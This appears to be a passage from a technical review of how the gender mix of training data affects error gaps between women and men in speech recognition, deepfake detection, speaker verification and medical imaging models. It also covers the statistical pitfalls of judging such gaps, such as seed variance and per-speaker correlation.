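| Contrastive, high weight | 0.0000001 | 5.61 / 10.08 | 8.16 / 8.98 | 26.33 / 29.08 | 19.27 / 20.80 |

The models fall into two groups that match their learning rates. The two contrastive models were trained on the same data, but the one with the high learning rate resembles the model trained on the full set, and the one with the low rate resembles the balanced model. The learning rate (or the batch size, which changed with it) therefore explains the pattern better than the gender mix does.

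Women's share differed by only about four percentage points, so a large effect of the mix would be surprising. In the worked example with equal floors, reducing women's share from 53 to 50 per cent changed the gap by 0.13 points.

The Fair-Speech results may also overstate the benefit of strong fine-tuning. ElGhazaly and colleagues report that no speaker appears in both their training and test recordings, but they don't explain how they ensured this. In *Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?*, Herron, Hjuler and colleagues (2026) point out that Fair-Speech has no speaker labels, so they had to group its recordings by voice similarity before dividing them. If some speakers were in both the training and test recordings, the model that changed most during fine-tuning would have benefited most from the overlap.

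Using a larger model narrows the gap on Fair-Speech without any fine-tuning. Ginjala and colleagues measured a gap of +6.8 points for Whisper small, +3.1 for medium and +2.2 for large, and the WERs for both women and men fell at each step. All these figures include the effect of the ethnic imbalance among Fair-Speech's speakers, which balancing by gender alone does not remove.

### Varying the mix in pre-training

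If fine-tuning cannot undo what a model learned earlier, the gender mix in pre-training may matter more. Two teams tested this in the early years of self-supervised speech models, which learn from recordings without transcripts.

In *Don't Speak Too Fast*, Meng, Chou and colleagues (2021) pre-trained two types of small model, TERA and APC, on 100-hour sets of speech from LibriSpeech. TERA learns to restore altered stretches of sound, and APC learns to predict what sound comes next. Women supplied 0, 10, 20, 50, 80, 90 or 100 per cent of the speech. The researchers trained each type on three random sets per mix and on LibriSpeech's own balanced 100-hour set, which made 22 models of each type.

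They attached a simple classifier to each model and tested it on five tasks, without building full recognisers or measuring WER. The task closest to speech recognition was identifying phonemes, the distinct sounds that make up words. The others were spotting keywords, identifying speakers, working out the intent of a spoken command and recognising emotions.

Balanced pre-training generally gave the best results, and most models did worst when all the speech came from one gender. But when 10 or 20 per cent came from the other gender, most of this gap disappeared, and models often matched the balanced ones and sometimes beat them. Meng and colleagues concluded that pre-training data does not need to be balanced for the best performance.

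The mix had more effect on the separate results for each gender, mainly in speaker identification and APC's phoneme recognition. Accuracy for each gender fell quickly as its share of the training data approached zero. Again, adding 10 to 20 per cent women's speech to an all-male set was enough to close the gap. This matches the own-group term in the formula, in which a group's first recordings help far more than later ones.

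The random selection of training recordings affected TERA more than APC. APC's results formed a fairly smooth curve across the gender mixes, while TERA's varied more between training sets with the same mix. The researchers also compared how the models represented the same test recordings internally. APC models were more alike the closer their gender mixes were, but TERA models with the same mix were no more alike than those with different mixes. If the researchers had trained only one TERA model per mix, they could easily have found an apparent best mix that was due to the selection of recordings.

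These models were weak even for their time, and got about half of all phonemes wrong. Changes in speaking rate had a large effect by comparison. Doubling the speed of all the pre-training recordings raised TERA's phoneme error rate from 50 to 65 per cent.

### Single-gender pre-training in French

The French TED experiment used much larger models. In *A Study of Gender Impact in Self-supervised Models for Speech-to-Text Systems* (2022), Zanon Boito, Besacier and colleagues used each of their five pre-trained wav2vec 2.0 models in two ways. In one, they froze its weights and trained a separate recogniser on its output. In the other, they fine-tuned the whole model. The transcribed talks were the same balanced set throughout. Each cell below gives women's WER and then men's:

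| Women's share of pre-training hours | Total hours | WER, frozen model | Gender gap | WER, fine-tuned model | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,006 | 23.4 / 25.4 | +2.0 points | 18.5 / 21.0 | +2.5 points |
| 100% | 1,041 | 22.3 / 25.7 | +3.4 points | 17.7 / 20.9 | +3.2 points |
| 52.5% | 1,096 | 22.9 / 25.9 | +3.0 points | 13.0 / 15.3 | +2.3 points |
| 35.2% | 2,933 | 20.9 / 22.1 | +1.2 points | 13.5 / 15.5 | +2.0 points |
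| 13.4%, with 62.6% unlabelled | 7,739 | 21.3 / 23.1 | +1.8 points | 13.2 / 15.9 | +2.7 points |

With frozen models, replacing all the men's speech in pre-training with women's made little difference. Women's WER fell by 1.1 points and men's rose by 0.3. The three models pre-trained on about 1,000 hours had overall WERs between 24.3 and 24.8 per cent, all within the researchers' uncertainty range for one of them (24.0 to 25.5). Models with more pre-training data did better for both genders, even though they had a smaller known share of women's speech.

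When fine-tuned, the mixed models did much better than the single-gender ones. Men's WER was 21.0 per cent after pre-training on men alone and 15.3 per cent after pre-training on the nearly balanced collection of similar size, which had only about half as much men's speech. The researchers suggested that speech from one gender helps a model to transcribe the other.

But the nearly balanced model also had other advantages. It went through 200,000 weight updates in pre-training, while technical problems stopped the single-gender models at 125,000. Zanon Boito and colleagues argue that this did not matter, because the single-gender models had already reached a lower error on the pre-training task. The nearly balanced collection also seems to have contained only audiobooks, since its total length exactly matches that of the audiobooks in the researchers' list of sources. Audiobooks made up only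 a little over half of each single-gender set, and most of the rest was radio. So the large difference in WER may not come from gender alone.

The gap between men and women changed little. Men had a higher WER with all ten recognisers, by 1.2 to 3.4 points, even after pre-training on men alone. But the test set contained only six men and four women, so a few speakers who were hard to recognise could explain why men always had the higher WER.

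A second test, which translated French speech into other languages, shows that we may learn little about voices from such a gap. The researchers scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one (higher is better). With the nearly balanced model, translations into English scored higher for women's talks (14.1 against 12.6), while translations into Portuguese scored higher for men's (9.7 against 7.9). The French test recordings were the same for both languages, but the amount of translation training data differed, so the voices alone cannot have caused the reversal.

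### Where gaps arise inside a model

In *Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?*, Herron and colleagues looked for the stage at which pre-trained models begin to favour some groups. They examined seven self-supervised models and the part of Whisper medium that processes sound. Each model processes a recording in a series of layers, and each layer transforms the output of the one before. The researchers froze each model and trained a very simple recogniser, called a probe, on the output of each layer. A probe has so few weights of its own that any difference between groups should come mostly from the model. They repeated every experiment five times.

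On the audio company Sonos's voice-control recordings of 1,038 speakers, the probes did worse with children and non-native speakers from the first layers. These differences grew in the later layers, where recognition was most accurate. Fine-tuning the models on transcribed speech reduced errors overall but left the differences between groups almost unchanged, even with a training method designed to improve fairness. Herron and colleagues concluded that a model acquires most of its bias in pre-training and that this bias is hard to remove by fine-tuning.

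Gender was the exception to this pattern in their results. If it had not been, changing the mix of a fine-tuning set would be a weak remedy. The difference between women and men in speech recognition hardly changed from layer to layer, and the link between lower error and greater bias was statistically significant for factors such as age and native language, but not for gender. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how a gender gap arises in models that have a large one. The researchers also did not vary the gender mix of the pre-training data.

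*Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings* (Herron, Rossato and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, varied the gender mix only in the data used to train probes, which identified phonemes from the output of six models. Some probes learned from women only, some from men only and some from equal numbers of each, with the same total number of speakers every time. The researchers drew new speakers for each of five repetitions. When comparing women and men, they left out children, non-native speakers and anyone with an ethnicity label so that those factors would not distort the result.

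The researchers wanted to distinguish two reasons why a model might do worse with a group. The model might represent a phoneme in a systematically different way for that group, so that a probe trained on other people's speech fails to recognise it. Training on the group's own speech should then help. Alternatively, the representations might be centred in the same place as other people's but more scattered, and then a different training mix would do little good.

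Training probes on a speaker's own gender helped for both women and men in the early layers. The benefit was smaller in the later layers, which identify phonemes better, though it remained statistically significant for some models. Probes trained on one gender did worse with the other, and balanced training almost always gave the best overall results. At each model's best layer, the gap between the genders with balanced probes was 0.03 to 0.86 per cent, compared with 2.7 to 4.2 per cent between children and adults. Women's and men's phonemes were about equally scattered.

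Women's and men's speech mostly had similar representations here, which is close to the condition under which Alloula and colleagues' theorem limits the effect of the mix. The symmetry premise also nearly holds, since women's and men's speech seem about equally hard to recognise in these clean recordings. Under those conditions, a balanced mix should give nearly equal errors, and it did. A full recogniser has many more weights to adjust than a probe, so it could respond more strongly to the mix.

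### The experiments compared

Only Meng and colleagues, and Herron, Rossato and colleagues in their phoneme study, trained several models at every mix, using different speakers for each model. In both studies, balanced data gave the best results in most cases. The results that favour some other mix come from experiments with one model per mix. However, neither study included a mix between 50 and 80 per cent women, so the best mix could still lie in the range that ElGhazaly and colleagues recommended.

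| Experiment | Model and stage | Women's share tested | Models per mix | Mix with smallest gap | Mix with lowest overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garnerin and colleagues | LibriSpeech recogniser, from scratch | 0, 30, 50, 70, 100% of books | 1, plus two more draws at 50% | 70% | 70% in the main experiment, 50% with the extra draws |
| Fucci and colleagues | TED recogniser, from scratch | 30, 40, 70% of voices, some altered | 1 | 30% or 70%, depending on the test set | 40% |
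| Maison and Estève | French wav2vec 2.0, fine-tuning | 0, 50, 100% of utterances | 1 | 100% | 50% |
| ElGhazaly and colleagues, February 2025 | Whisper small, fine-tuning | Eleven mixes, 0 to 100% of chapters | 1 | 0%, then 60% | 70% |
| ElGhazaly and colleagues, November 2025 | Whisper small, fine-tuning | 50, 54% of utterances, with different learning rates | 1 | 54% on three of four test sets | 50% on three of four test sets |
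| Meng and colleagues | TERA and APC, pre-training | 0, 10, 20, 50, 80, 90, 100% of hours | 3, or 4 at 50% | Varied by task | Usually 50%, sometimes matched by 10 to 90% |
| Zanon Boito and colleagues, models with about 1,000 hours | French wav2vec 2.0, pre-training | 0, 52.5, 100% of hours | 1 | 0% if frozen, 52.5% if fine-tuned | 100% if frozen, 52.5% if fine-tuned |
| Herron and colleagues | Phoneme probes on six fixed models | 0, 50, 100% of speakers | 5 | No significant gap with balanced training | 50% in almost all cases |

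## Controlled gender mixes in deepfake detection, speaker recognition and medical imaging

Most of the speech recognition experiments produced one model per gender mix, so it is hard to separate the effect of the mix from luck. Researchers in other fields have trained more models per mix on simpler tasks, where the model gives one answer per recording or image.

### Detecting fake speech

The strongest evidence for a balanced mix comes from audio deepfake detection, which means telling real speech from artificial imitations. For *What You Train Is What You Get*, Fursule, Nallaguntla and colleagues (2026) trained 288 detectors on nine gender mixes. They used ASVspoof5, a collection of real speech and fake speech made in 32 ways, known as attacks. Some attacks generate speech from text, some convert one person's recording into another's voice, and others distort fake speech to fool detectors.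 Each mix had 32 detectors, each trained to recognise a different attack.

A detector gives each recording a score for how likely it is to be fake, and flags any recording above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real speech. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the percentage of fakes missed equals the percentage of real recordings wrongly flagged. A detector with an EER of 3 per cent misses 3 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 3 per cent of real recordings at that threshold. Random guessing gives an EER of 50 per cent. Fursule and colleagues calculated women's and men's EERs separately, each at its own threshold. The gender gap here is men's EER minus women's.

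The pools of training speech were almost the same size, with about 219,000 utterances from women and 220,000 from men. Every mix used all of one gender's pool and none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the other's. The last column of the table is for attacks that the detectors had not trained on:

| Women's share of utterances | Size of set (one gender's pool = 1) | Women's EER | Men's EER | Gender gap | Gender gap, unseen attacks |
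|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 5.06% | 2.78% | −2.28 points | −1.35 points |
| 20% | 1.25 | 3.29% | 1.17% | −2.13 points | −1.10 points |
| 33% | 1.5 | 2.32% | 1.10% | −1.22 points | −0.82 points |
| 43% | 1.75 | 1.67% | 1.05% | −0.62 points | −0.57 points |
| 50% | 2 | 2.23% | 2.18% | −0.05 points | −0.45 points |
| 57% | 1.75 | 1.14% | 1.57% | +0.43 points | −0.30 points |
| 67% | 1.5 | 1.13% | 2.17% | +1.04 points | −0.20 points |
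| 80% | 1.25 | 1.21% | 3.15% | +1.94 points | +0.06 points |
| 100% | 1 | 2.78% | 4.69% | +1.91 points | +0.38 points |

For attacks included in the training data, the gap between women's and men's error rates is much as theory predicts. It crosses zero only once, when close to 50 per cent of the training speech is from women. Opposite mixes, such as 20 and 80 per cent women, have gaps of similar size in opposite directions, which suggests that women's and men's speech are about equally hard for these detectors. In 31 of the 32 attacks, the gender with less training speech had the higher error rate.

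Fursule and colleagues also averaged the size of the gap over all attacks, ignoring its direction. This average was 2.276 points after training on men alone, 1.917 on women alone and 0.273 on the full pool of both. The table shows an even smaller gap for the full pool because attacks that favoured women partly cancelled out those that favoured men.

The training sets differ in size because the researchers added speech from one gender without removing any from the other. As they added men's speech to the women's pool, taking women's share from 80 to 57 per cent, men's EER halved while women's hardly changed. Adding women's speech to the men's pool had a similar effect with the genders reversed. The Sheffield experiment could not show this, because each added chapter read by a woman replaced one read by a man. Across these six mixes, adding speech from the under-represented gender helped that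 gender without harming the other.

The result for the full pool is harder to explain. The pool contains all the speech in the 43 and 57 per cent mixes, yet training on it gave a higher EER for both women and men than training on either mix. Adding the last quarter of the men's speech to the 57 per cent mix raised men's EER from 1.57 to 2.18 per cent and nearly doubled women's. The single-gender sets also gave surprisingly high error rates. The full pool and the two single-gender sets were the study's baseline, and the other six mixes were tested in a separate part, so something besides the mix may have differed between the two groups.

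The case for balance does not depend on that result, because a straight line between the results for the mixes with 43 and 57 per cent women puts equal errors at about 51 per cent women. But the full pool had a higher worst-group error (2.23 per cent) than the mix with 57 per cent women (1.57 per cent). The average size of the gap in that mix was 0.438 points, also below the 0.5 points that Fursule and colleagues treat as meaningful in practice.

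The study has other weaknesses. The researchers divided the recordings by utterance, so they expect many speakers to be in both the training and test sets. Removing men's speech from training may therefore have removed recordings of men who were also in the test set, which could exaggerate the effect of the mix. The researchers also chose the utterances for each mix only once. The 32 detectors for a mix are not fully independent repetitions, because the attacks share speakers.

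Their significance test adds little. They resampled the results 1,000 times and used the share of gaps that were exactly zero as the p-value. A resampled gap is almost never exactly zero, so nearly any difference would count as significant.

Even the full pool is balanced only in total. Women supplied 51 per cent of its fake utterances but 44 per cent of its real ones, so a detector could learn a slight association between female voices and fakes.

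### Unseen attacks and pre-trained features

The detectors were much worse at recognising attacks they had not trained on, with EERs of 30 to 32 per cent. The gap still moved in women's favour as their share rose, but it reached zero at about 77 per cent women instead of 51. The average size of the gap, regardless of direction, was smallest with the full pool, at 1.49 points, and no mix exceeded 1.96. The best mix for unseen attacks therefore depends on whether gaps in opposite directions are allowed to cancel out.

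All 288 detectors used the output of WavLM, a speech model pre-trained on 94,000 hours of recordings without transcripts. Fursule and colleagues trained another 96 detectors on spectrograms, which show how much energy a sound has at each frequency. They concluded that balanced training nearly removed the gender gap with spectrograms but left it "largely intact" with WavLM.

| Features and test | Average gap, women only | Average gap, full pool | Reduction |
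|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram, same attack | 0.635 points | 0.063 points | 90% |
| WavLM, same attack | 1.917 points | 0.273 points | 86% |
| Spectrogram, unseen attacks | 0.944 points | 0.205 points | 78% |
| WavLM, unseen attacks | 1.591 points | 1.491 points | 6% |

Their conclusion holds only for the unseen attacks. On attacks seen in training, balancing the data removed nearly as large a share of the gap with WavLM as with spectrograms, though the gap left with WavLM was larger in absolute terms. The researchers attribute the remaining gap to what WavLM learned about gender in pre-training. This is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the pre-training data.

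### Recognising speakers

A speaker recognition system decides whether two recordings come from the same person, which allows a bank, for example, to use a customer's voice as a password. Fenu, Marras and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Voice Biometrics*, trained three types of network on two sets of English recordings from Common Voice:

| | Original set | Balanced set |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,118 | 310 |
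| Men | 5,028 | 310 |
| Women's share of speakers | 18% | 50% |
| Share of speakers aged 40 or over | 24% | 50% |

They tested the networks on 100 other people, half of them women. To make the test difficult, the recordings that the system should reject came from people of the same gender as the target speaker. On most measures, balanced training reduced the difference between women and men for all three networks. Overall accuracy did not fall, as the EER stayed at 11 per cent for two networks and dropped from 13 to 10 per cent for the third.

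The balanced set had only a tenth as many speakers overall and nearly three quarters fewer women. The gap between women and men still narrowed on most measures, which suggests that the gap depended more on the shares of women and men than on the number of women. In Maison and Estève's speech recognition experiment, by contrast, training on more speakers gave women better results than training on a higher share of women.

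Fenu and colleagues' experiment supports using training data with 50 per cent women rather than 18 per cent, but it cannot show whether 60 or 70 per cent would be better still. They balanced age at the same time as gender, so the change in age mix may have contributed to the improvement. They warn that a balanced set "does not necessarily guarantee fairness".

An unequal mix can also produce nearly equal errors. In *Fairness and Privacy in Voice Biometrics* (2023), Chouchane, Panariello and colleagues fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 for speaker recognition on 2,312 women and 3,682 men (39 per cent women). The EER was 3.05 per cent for women and 3.12 per cent for men. However, the test included only 15 women and 25 men, so the close match could be a coincidence.

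Separate EERs for each gender can also hide a problem, because a system in real use normally has one threshold for everybody. *Inclusive Speaker Verification with Adaptive thresholding* (2021) describes a system trained on 2,858 speakers of each gender. Even so, it needed different thresholds for women and men to keep the rate of wrongly accepted speakers at 1 per cent. With a single threshold, the system would wrongly accept speakers of one gender more often than the other.

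### Skin lesions

In *Dataset Distribution Impacts Model Fairness*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2024) trained networks to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones, using images from ISIC, a large public archive. Women supplied 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the images, and the researchers made five random selections for each mix.

Every set had equal numbers of malignant and benign lesions, and half of the patients of each gender were under 60. Changing the gender mix therefore did not change the balance of diagnoses or the share of patients under 60, which guards against the kind of confounding that Schrouff and colleagues describe.

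The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen malignant lesion a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A standard network did significantly better on men when 0 or 25 per cent of the training images came from women. The difference was not significant at 50 or 75 per cent, and the network did better on women when it had trained only on women.

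As the researchers list them, the training sets also differed in size. Including the images for checking progress during training, the balanced set had 8,824 images and the men-only set had 4,412. In a larger follow-up, *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026), the same team cut every set to 4,412 images and added mixes with 5 and 95 per cent women. They again made five selections per mix and tested three training methods, for a total of 105 training runs. The standard network gave these results:

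| Women's share of images | Which gender had the higher AUC |
|---|---|
| 0%, 5% and 25% | Men |
| 50%, 75% and 95% | About equal |
| 100% | Women, by a smaller margin than men's at 0% |

This pattern has no single fairest mix. The range of roughly equal results includes 50 per cent women and would also include the recommended 60 to 70 per cent. Women and men also did not benefit equally from images of their own gender. Men did about as well as women when they supplied only 5 per cent of the images, while women still did worse than men when they supplied 25 per cent.

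"About equal" is approximate, because the researchers judged the differences from plots and chose not to run significance tests with so few repetitions. Results could still differ by a point or two within the flat range. The other two training methods were meant to reduce bias but did not do so consistently. One of them did better on men when the training data was 75 per cent women.

Raumanns and colleagues also tested the trained networks on smartphone photographs from Brazil and on a collection from Italy. Accuracy fell on both, but on the Italian images the results for women and men stayed much closer together across all the mixes than on the ISIC images.

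The amount of training data may matter too. Raumanns and colleagues compare their results with those of Sies and colleagues, who studied a commercial skin cancer network trained on more than 150,000 images, mostly of men. That network showed no significant gender difference on a balanced test. This fits Rolf and colleagues' formula, in which the mix matters less as the training set grows.

### Chest X-rays

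A 2020 chest X-ray study by Larrazabal and colleagues made an influential case for gender balance in medical training data. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* summarises the study as directly linking a gender's share of the training images to accuracy for that gender. However, equal shares do not necessarily give equal accuracy.

In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) trained networks on two public X-ray collections, NIH and CheXpert. The training sets were all the same size and contained 0, 50 or 100 per cent women. They used one image per patient so that people with dozens of X-rays could not dominate the results. They trained a separate network for each disease and repeated the experiment with ten random divisions of the patients.

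For pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, the networks trained on NIH images did better with men at every mix, even when all the training images came from women. Those trained on CheXpert did better with women at every mix. The mix had a strong effect for some other diseases, but the networks did not consistently do better with the majority gender. If the gap already favours women at 50-50, as it did for pneumothorax on CheXpert, training on more women would probably widen it. Claucich and colleagues had found a slight advantage for a training mix of 60 per cent women on CheXpert, but for lung opacity.

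One proposed explanation was that breast tissue obscures the lungs in women's X-rays. Weng and colleagues cropped out the lower two fifths of each image to remove the breasts, but the gap remained. They also trained networks to detect pneumothorax on one collection and tested them on the other, with 50 per cent women in the training data. Large gaps appeared only when the test images came from NIH, whichever collection the network had trained on. Something about the NIH images or their labels seems to cause these gaps, and changing the gender mix in training would not remove that cause.

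Tutorial notes from FAIMI, a research workshop on fairness in medical imaging, cite a 2022 brain-scan study of Alzheimer's disease by Petersen and colleagues to illustrate that a model's results for a group do not always follow that group's share of the training data. Raumanns and colleagues cite another such study, by Klingenberg and colleagues, in which a network trained on equal numbers of women and men performed markedly better on women.

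### Differences from transcription

A speech recogniser produces a sequence of words and can use the surrounding words to work out an unclear one. Learning which words tend to occur together helps it transcribe both genders, so recordings of men can help it transcribe women, as they did in Garnerin and colleagues' experiment. In the deepfake experiment, women's EER hardly changed as the training set grew from a quarter to three quarters of the men's pool, then nearly doubled with the full pool.

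The gender mix may also matter more for detecting fakes and recognising speakers than for transcription, because those tasks depend on the sound of a voice, while a transcript should be the same whoever is speaking. Under the latent separation hypothesis, a model that represents women's and men's voices very differently for the first two tasks would be more sensitive to the mix. Meng and colleagues' pre-training experiment partly fits this idea, because the mix affected speaker identification more consistently than phoneme recognition.

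For these reasons, the 51 per cent estimate from deepfake detection and the flat range from skin lesions are poor guides to the exact percentage for a speech recogniser. The dependence on test data is more likely to carry over, because the direction of wav2vec 2.0's gender gap in speech recognition changes with the test set. Speech researchers could adapt Weng and colleagues' method by training recognisers on each of two collections at the same gender mix and testing every recogniser on both. If the gap depended on the test collection, as it did with the X-rays, adjusting the training mix to remove the gap in one collection could create a gap for other speakers.

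## How much the gender gap varies when the mix stays the same

Two recognisers trained on the same share of women's speech can have different gender gaps. If those gaps often differ by a point, a one-point difference between two mixes may not be caused by the mix. Among Garnerin and colleagues' three 50-50 sets, the choice of training speakers changed the gap by about half a point. The training seed, the choice of test speakers and the scoring method can also change it.

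### The training seed

The seed fixes the random steps in training, such as the order in which the network receives the recordings. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, measured how much the seed affects the differences between groups of speakers. They fine-tuned Granite-Speech-2B, in which one network analyses the sound, a small network called a projector compresses the result into fewer units, and a language model turns these into a transcript.

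The researchers trained only the projector and some weights added to the language model, using 460 hours of clean LibriSpeech recordings. They trained six copies that differed only in seed. They also trained copies with more or less compression, to compare the seed's effect with that of a design choice.

On held-out clean LibriSpeech recordings, the six copies' WERs were within 0.04 points of each other, so testing on LibriSpeech alone would have made them look equally good. On Common Voice, their WERs differed by up to 8.57 points, and the copy that did best on LibriSpeech had the highest WER.

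The usual uncertainty range, a bootstrap interval, does not reveal this problem because it resamples the test utterances but always uses the output of the same trained model. For Black speakers in Fair-Speech, the bootstrap interval for one copy was 1.76 points wide, while the six copies had WERs up to 4.68 points apart. More test data does not help either. When the researchers enlarged their test of different accents from 2,333 to 8,998 utterances, the bootstrap interval for the ratio between the worst and best groups became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation of that ratio across seeds only fell from 1.27 to 1.22.

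### The seed and the gender gap

To compare the two influences directly, Ginjala and colleagues combined three seeds with three levels of compression. They then calculated how much of the variation across the nine runs went with each. The gap here is the difference between the highest and lowest group WER, divided by the overall WER:

| Gap on Fair-Speech | Share of variation due to seed | Share due to compression |
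|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | 85.3% | 8.3% |
| Gender | 9.4% | 87.5% |
| Age | 4.9% | 90.8% |

The result for ethnicity does not hold for gender, where the seed's share of the variation was low. Compression had a large effect on the gender gap, which lowered the seed's share of the total, so the seed may still affect that gap considerably. In an experiment that varied the gender mix instead of compression, the seed could cause most of the variation if the mix had little effect. When the researchers included three more seeds at the standard compression, the seed's share for gender rose to 52.5 per cent.

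A more useful figure is the absolute size of the variation. Across the six seeds, the ratio between the higher and lower gender WER had a standard deviation of 0.193. Two runs both vary, so the difference between them has a standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, and chance alone would produce a difference above

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times 0.193 \approx 0.53$$

only about one time in twenty. Suppose women's WER is 6 per cent in two recognisers, while men's is 9 per cent in one and 12 per cent in the other. The ratios are 1.5 and 2.0, so even this difference, between gaps of 3 and 6 points, falls just short of the threshold.

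In the Fair-Speech results that ElGhazaly and colleagues published in November 2025, the ratio was 1.61 for the model trained on 54 per cent women and 1.78 for the balanced one. That difference of 0.17 is well below the threshold. But the threshold is a rough guide, since it comes from six runs of a different model. Ginjala and colleagues describe their estimates as accurate only to an order of magnitude.

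The seed probably matters less when the test speech resembles the training speech, as it did in the eleven-mix Whisper experiment. When Ginjala and colleagues tested Granite on LibriSpeech's harder "other" recordings, the standard deviation across seeds was 4.7 per cent of the average WER. If Whisper varied by the same proportion, its standard deviation would be about 0.4 points at a WER of 9 per cent, and two runs would rarely differ by more than 1.2 points. The seed alone may not explain the jumps of 1.5 and 2.3 points in overall WER on either side of the 70 per cent mix. However, Whisper may vary more than Granite, and the selection of chapters also changed from one model to the next.

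### More data and the order of training

Adding about 500 hours of harder LibriSpeech recordings, for a total of 960 hours, made the seed less important. The seed caused more variation than compression in 23 of 30 combinations of speaker group and fairness measure at 460 hours, but in only 6 at 960 hours.

The larger amount of data is probably not the whole reason. Going from 100 to 460 hours of clean speech increased the variation between seeds by 37 per cent, so the greater variety of the harder recordings may have helped reduce it. Training on the 460 hours three times instead of once also increased the variation. The Whisper training sets were about as large but included harder recordings, so the 460-hour results may overstate the effect of the seed in the Whisper experiments.

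Every copy of Granite started from identical weights, so the seed could affect training mainly through the order of the data and through dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. When the researchers disabled dropout, 78 per cent of the standard deviation in the ethnicity gap remained. Data order is therefore probably the main cause of the variation, although small differences in how the hardware adds up numbers may also contribute.

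Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, had already traced such differences to data order in simpler models. One of their networks used US census data to predict whether someone had a high income. They trained it 50 times with different starting weights and the same data order, then 50 times with the same weights and different orders. Fairness between women and men varied far more when the order changed than when the starting weights did, while overall accuracy stayed fairly stable.

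The network's predictions were least stable for women with high incomes, the group with the fewest training examples. As training continued, the share of these women whose predicted income changed was almost twice as high as in any other group. If speech recognisers behave the same way, a single training run with 10 or 90 per cent women is a less reliable guide to the gender gap than a single run with 50 per cent.

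The data used last in training also had a strong influence. Ganesh and colleagues could raise accuracy for some groups and lower it for others by reordering the data for one final pass, with little effect on overall accuracy. This could matter for the eleven Whisper models, because the random order determined which recordings each one was trained on last.

Ganesh and colleagues also found a way to estimate the variation with less computation. Fairness scores recorded after successive passes through the data in one run had almost the same distribution as the final scores from 200 separate runs. They used small classifiers trained for hundreds of passes, so the result may not hold for a recogniser fine-tuned for one pass or less.

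### Why utterances from one speaker are not independent

Test results also depend on whose speech the test set contains. If a man has a poor microphone or an unfamiliar accent, a recogniser will probably make many errors on all his utterances. Recording another hundred of them improves the estimate of his WER but barely improves the estimate for other men.

An ordinary bootstrap ignores this and treats every utterance as separate evidence. If each speaker has $d$ utterances and the errors in any two of them have correlation $\rho$, a valid interval for an average is wider than the ordinary one by a factor of about

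$$\sqrt{1 + (d-1)\rho}$$

The "other" test set has 2,939 utterances from 33 speakers, or about 89 each. Even a correlation of 0.05 between utterances from the same speaker would make a valid confidence interval 2.3 times as wide as one that treats all utterances as independent.

Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, recommend resampling whole blocks of related utterances, such as all those from one speaker. When they compared two recognisers on real speech, this made the confidence interval for the difference in WER about 1.5 times as wide for conversations and twice as wide for meetings. In simulations using blocks of 30 utterances with a correlation of 0.4, ordinary 95 per cent intervals contained the true difference only 41 per cent of the time, while blockwise intervals contained it 96 per cent of the time.

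Resampling by speaker makes little difference when most speakers contribute only one or two utterances. In Ginjala and colleagues' accent test, 6,048 people supplied the 8,998 utterances, and the correction changed the intervals by no more than 4 per cent.

### Opposite gender gaps on LibriSpeech

Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021), in *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, showed how this affects a gender comparison. They trained a recogniser on LibriSpeech and tested it on both the clean and the "other" test sets. They compared an ordinary bootstrap with a statistical model in which the expected number of errors in utterance $j$ by speaker $i$ is $\lambda_{ij}$:

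$$\log \lambda_{ij} = \log N_{ij} + \mu_{\text{gender}} + r_i$$

Here $N_{ij}$ is the number of words in the utterance, $\mu_{\text{gender}}$ is the effect of gender, and $r_i$ is a random amount by which speaker $i$ is easier or harder to recognise than others of the same gender. They also fitted a version that accounted for the content of the text. The table gives men's WER divided by women's, with 95 per cent intervals:

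| Test set | Ordinary bootstrap | Allowing for speakers | Allowing for speakers and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, 20 women and 20 men | 0.86 (0.76 to 0.97) | 0.88 (0.67 to 1.14) | 1.01 (0.76 to 1.33) |
| Other, 17 women and 16 men | 1.34 (1.23 to 1.46) | 1.28 (0.93 to 1.76) | 1.19 (0.87 to 1.64) |

Under the ordinary bootstrap, the same recogniser appears to have two significant gender gaps in opposite directions. Neither gap is significant after allowing for differences between speakers. Both also shrink after allowing for the text, so part of each gap may come from what the women and men happened to read.

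The eleven Whisper models were tested on the same 33 speakers as in the second row. If the relative uncertainty was similar, the interval around the +0.09-point gap for the model trained on 60 per cent women would run from about −2.4 to +3.5 points.

All eleven models were tested on the same speakers, so this uncertainty partly cancels out when comparing mixes. However, it directly affects the estimate of which mix gives a zero gap. In the worked example with equal floors, errors were equal at 59 per cent women. If the men in the test set were harder to recognise than men in general, adding half a point to their WER at every mix, errors would appear equal at 48 per cent. A different group of test speakers could therefore change the recommendation from more women to more men.

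### How many speakers a test needs

Because Herron and colleagues average by speaker, they treat the speakers, not the utterances, as the sample. The number of speakers needed in each group is

$$n > \frac{2(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the difference to detect and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of WER between speakers. The value of $z_\alpha$ depends on the acceptable risk of a false alarm, and $z_\beta$ on the desired chance of detecting a real difference.

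Their figure of about 35 speakers per group to detect a 10-point difference assumes a standard deviation of 15 points, a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detection. They describe a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction, but that test has $z_\alpha = 1.64$ and requires 28 speakers per group. The figure of 35 matches a two-sided test, with $z_\alpha = 1.96$. A two-sided test suits gender better because the gap can favour either women or men.

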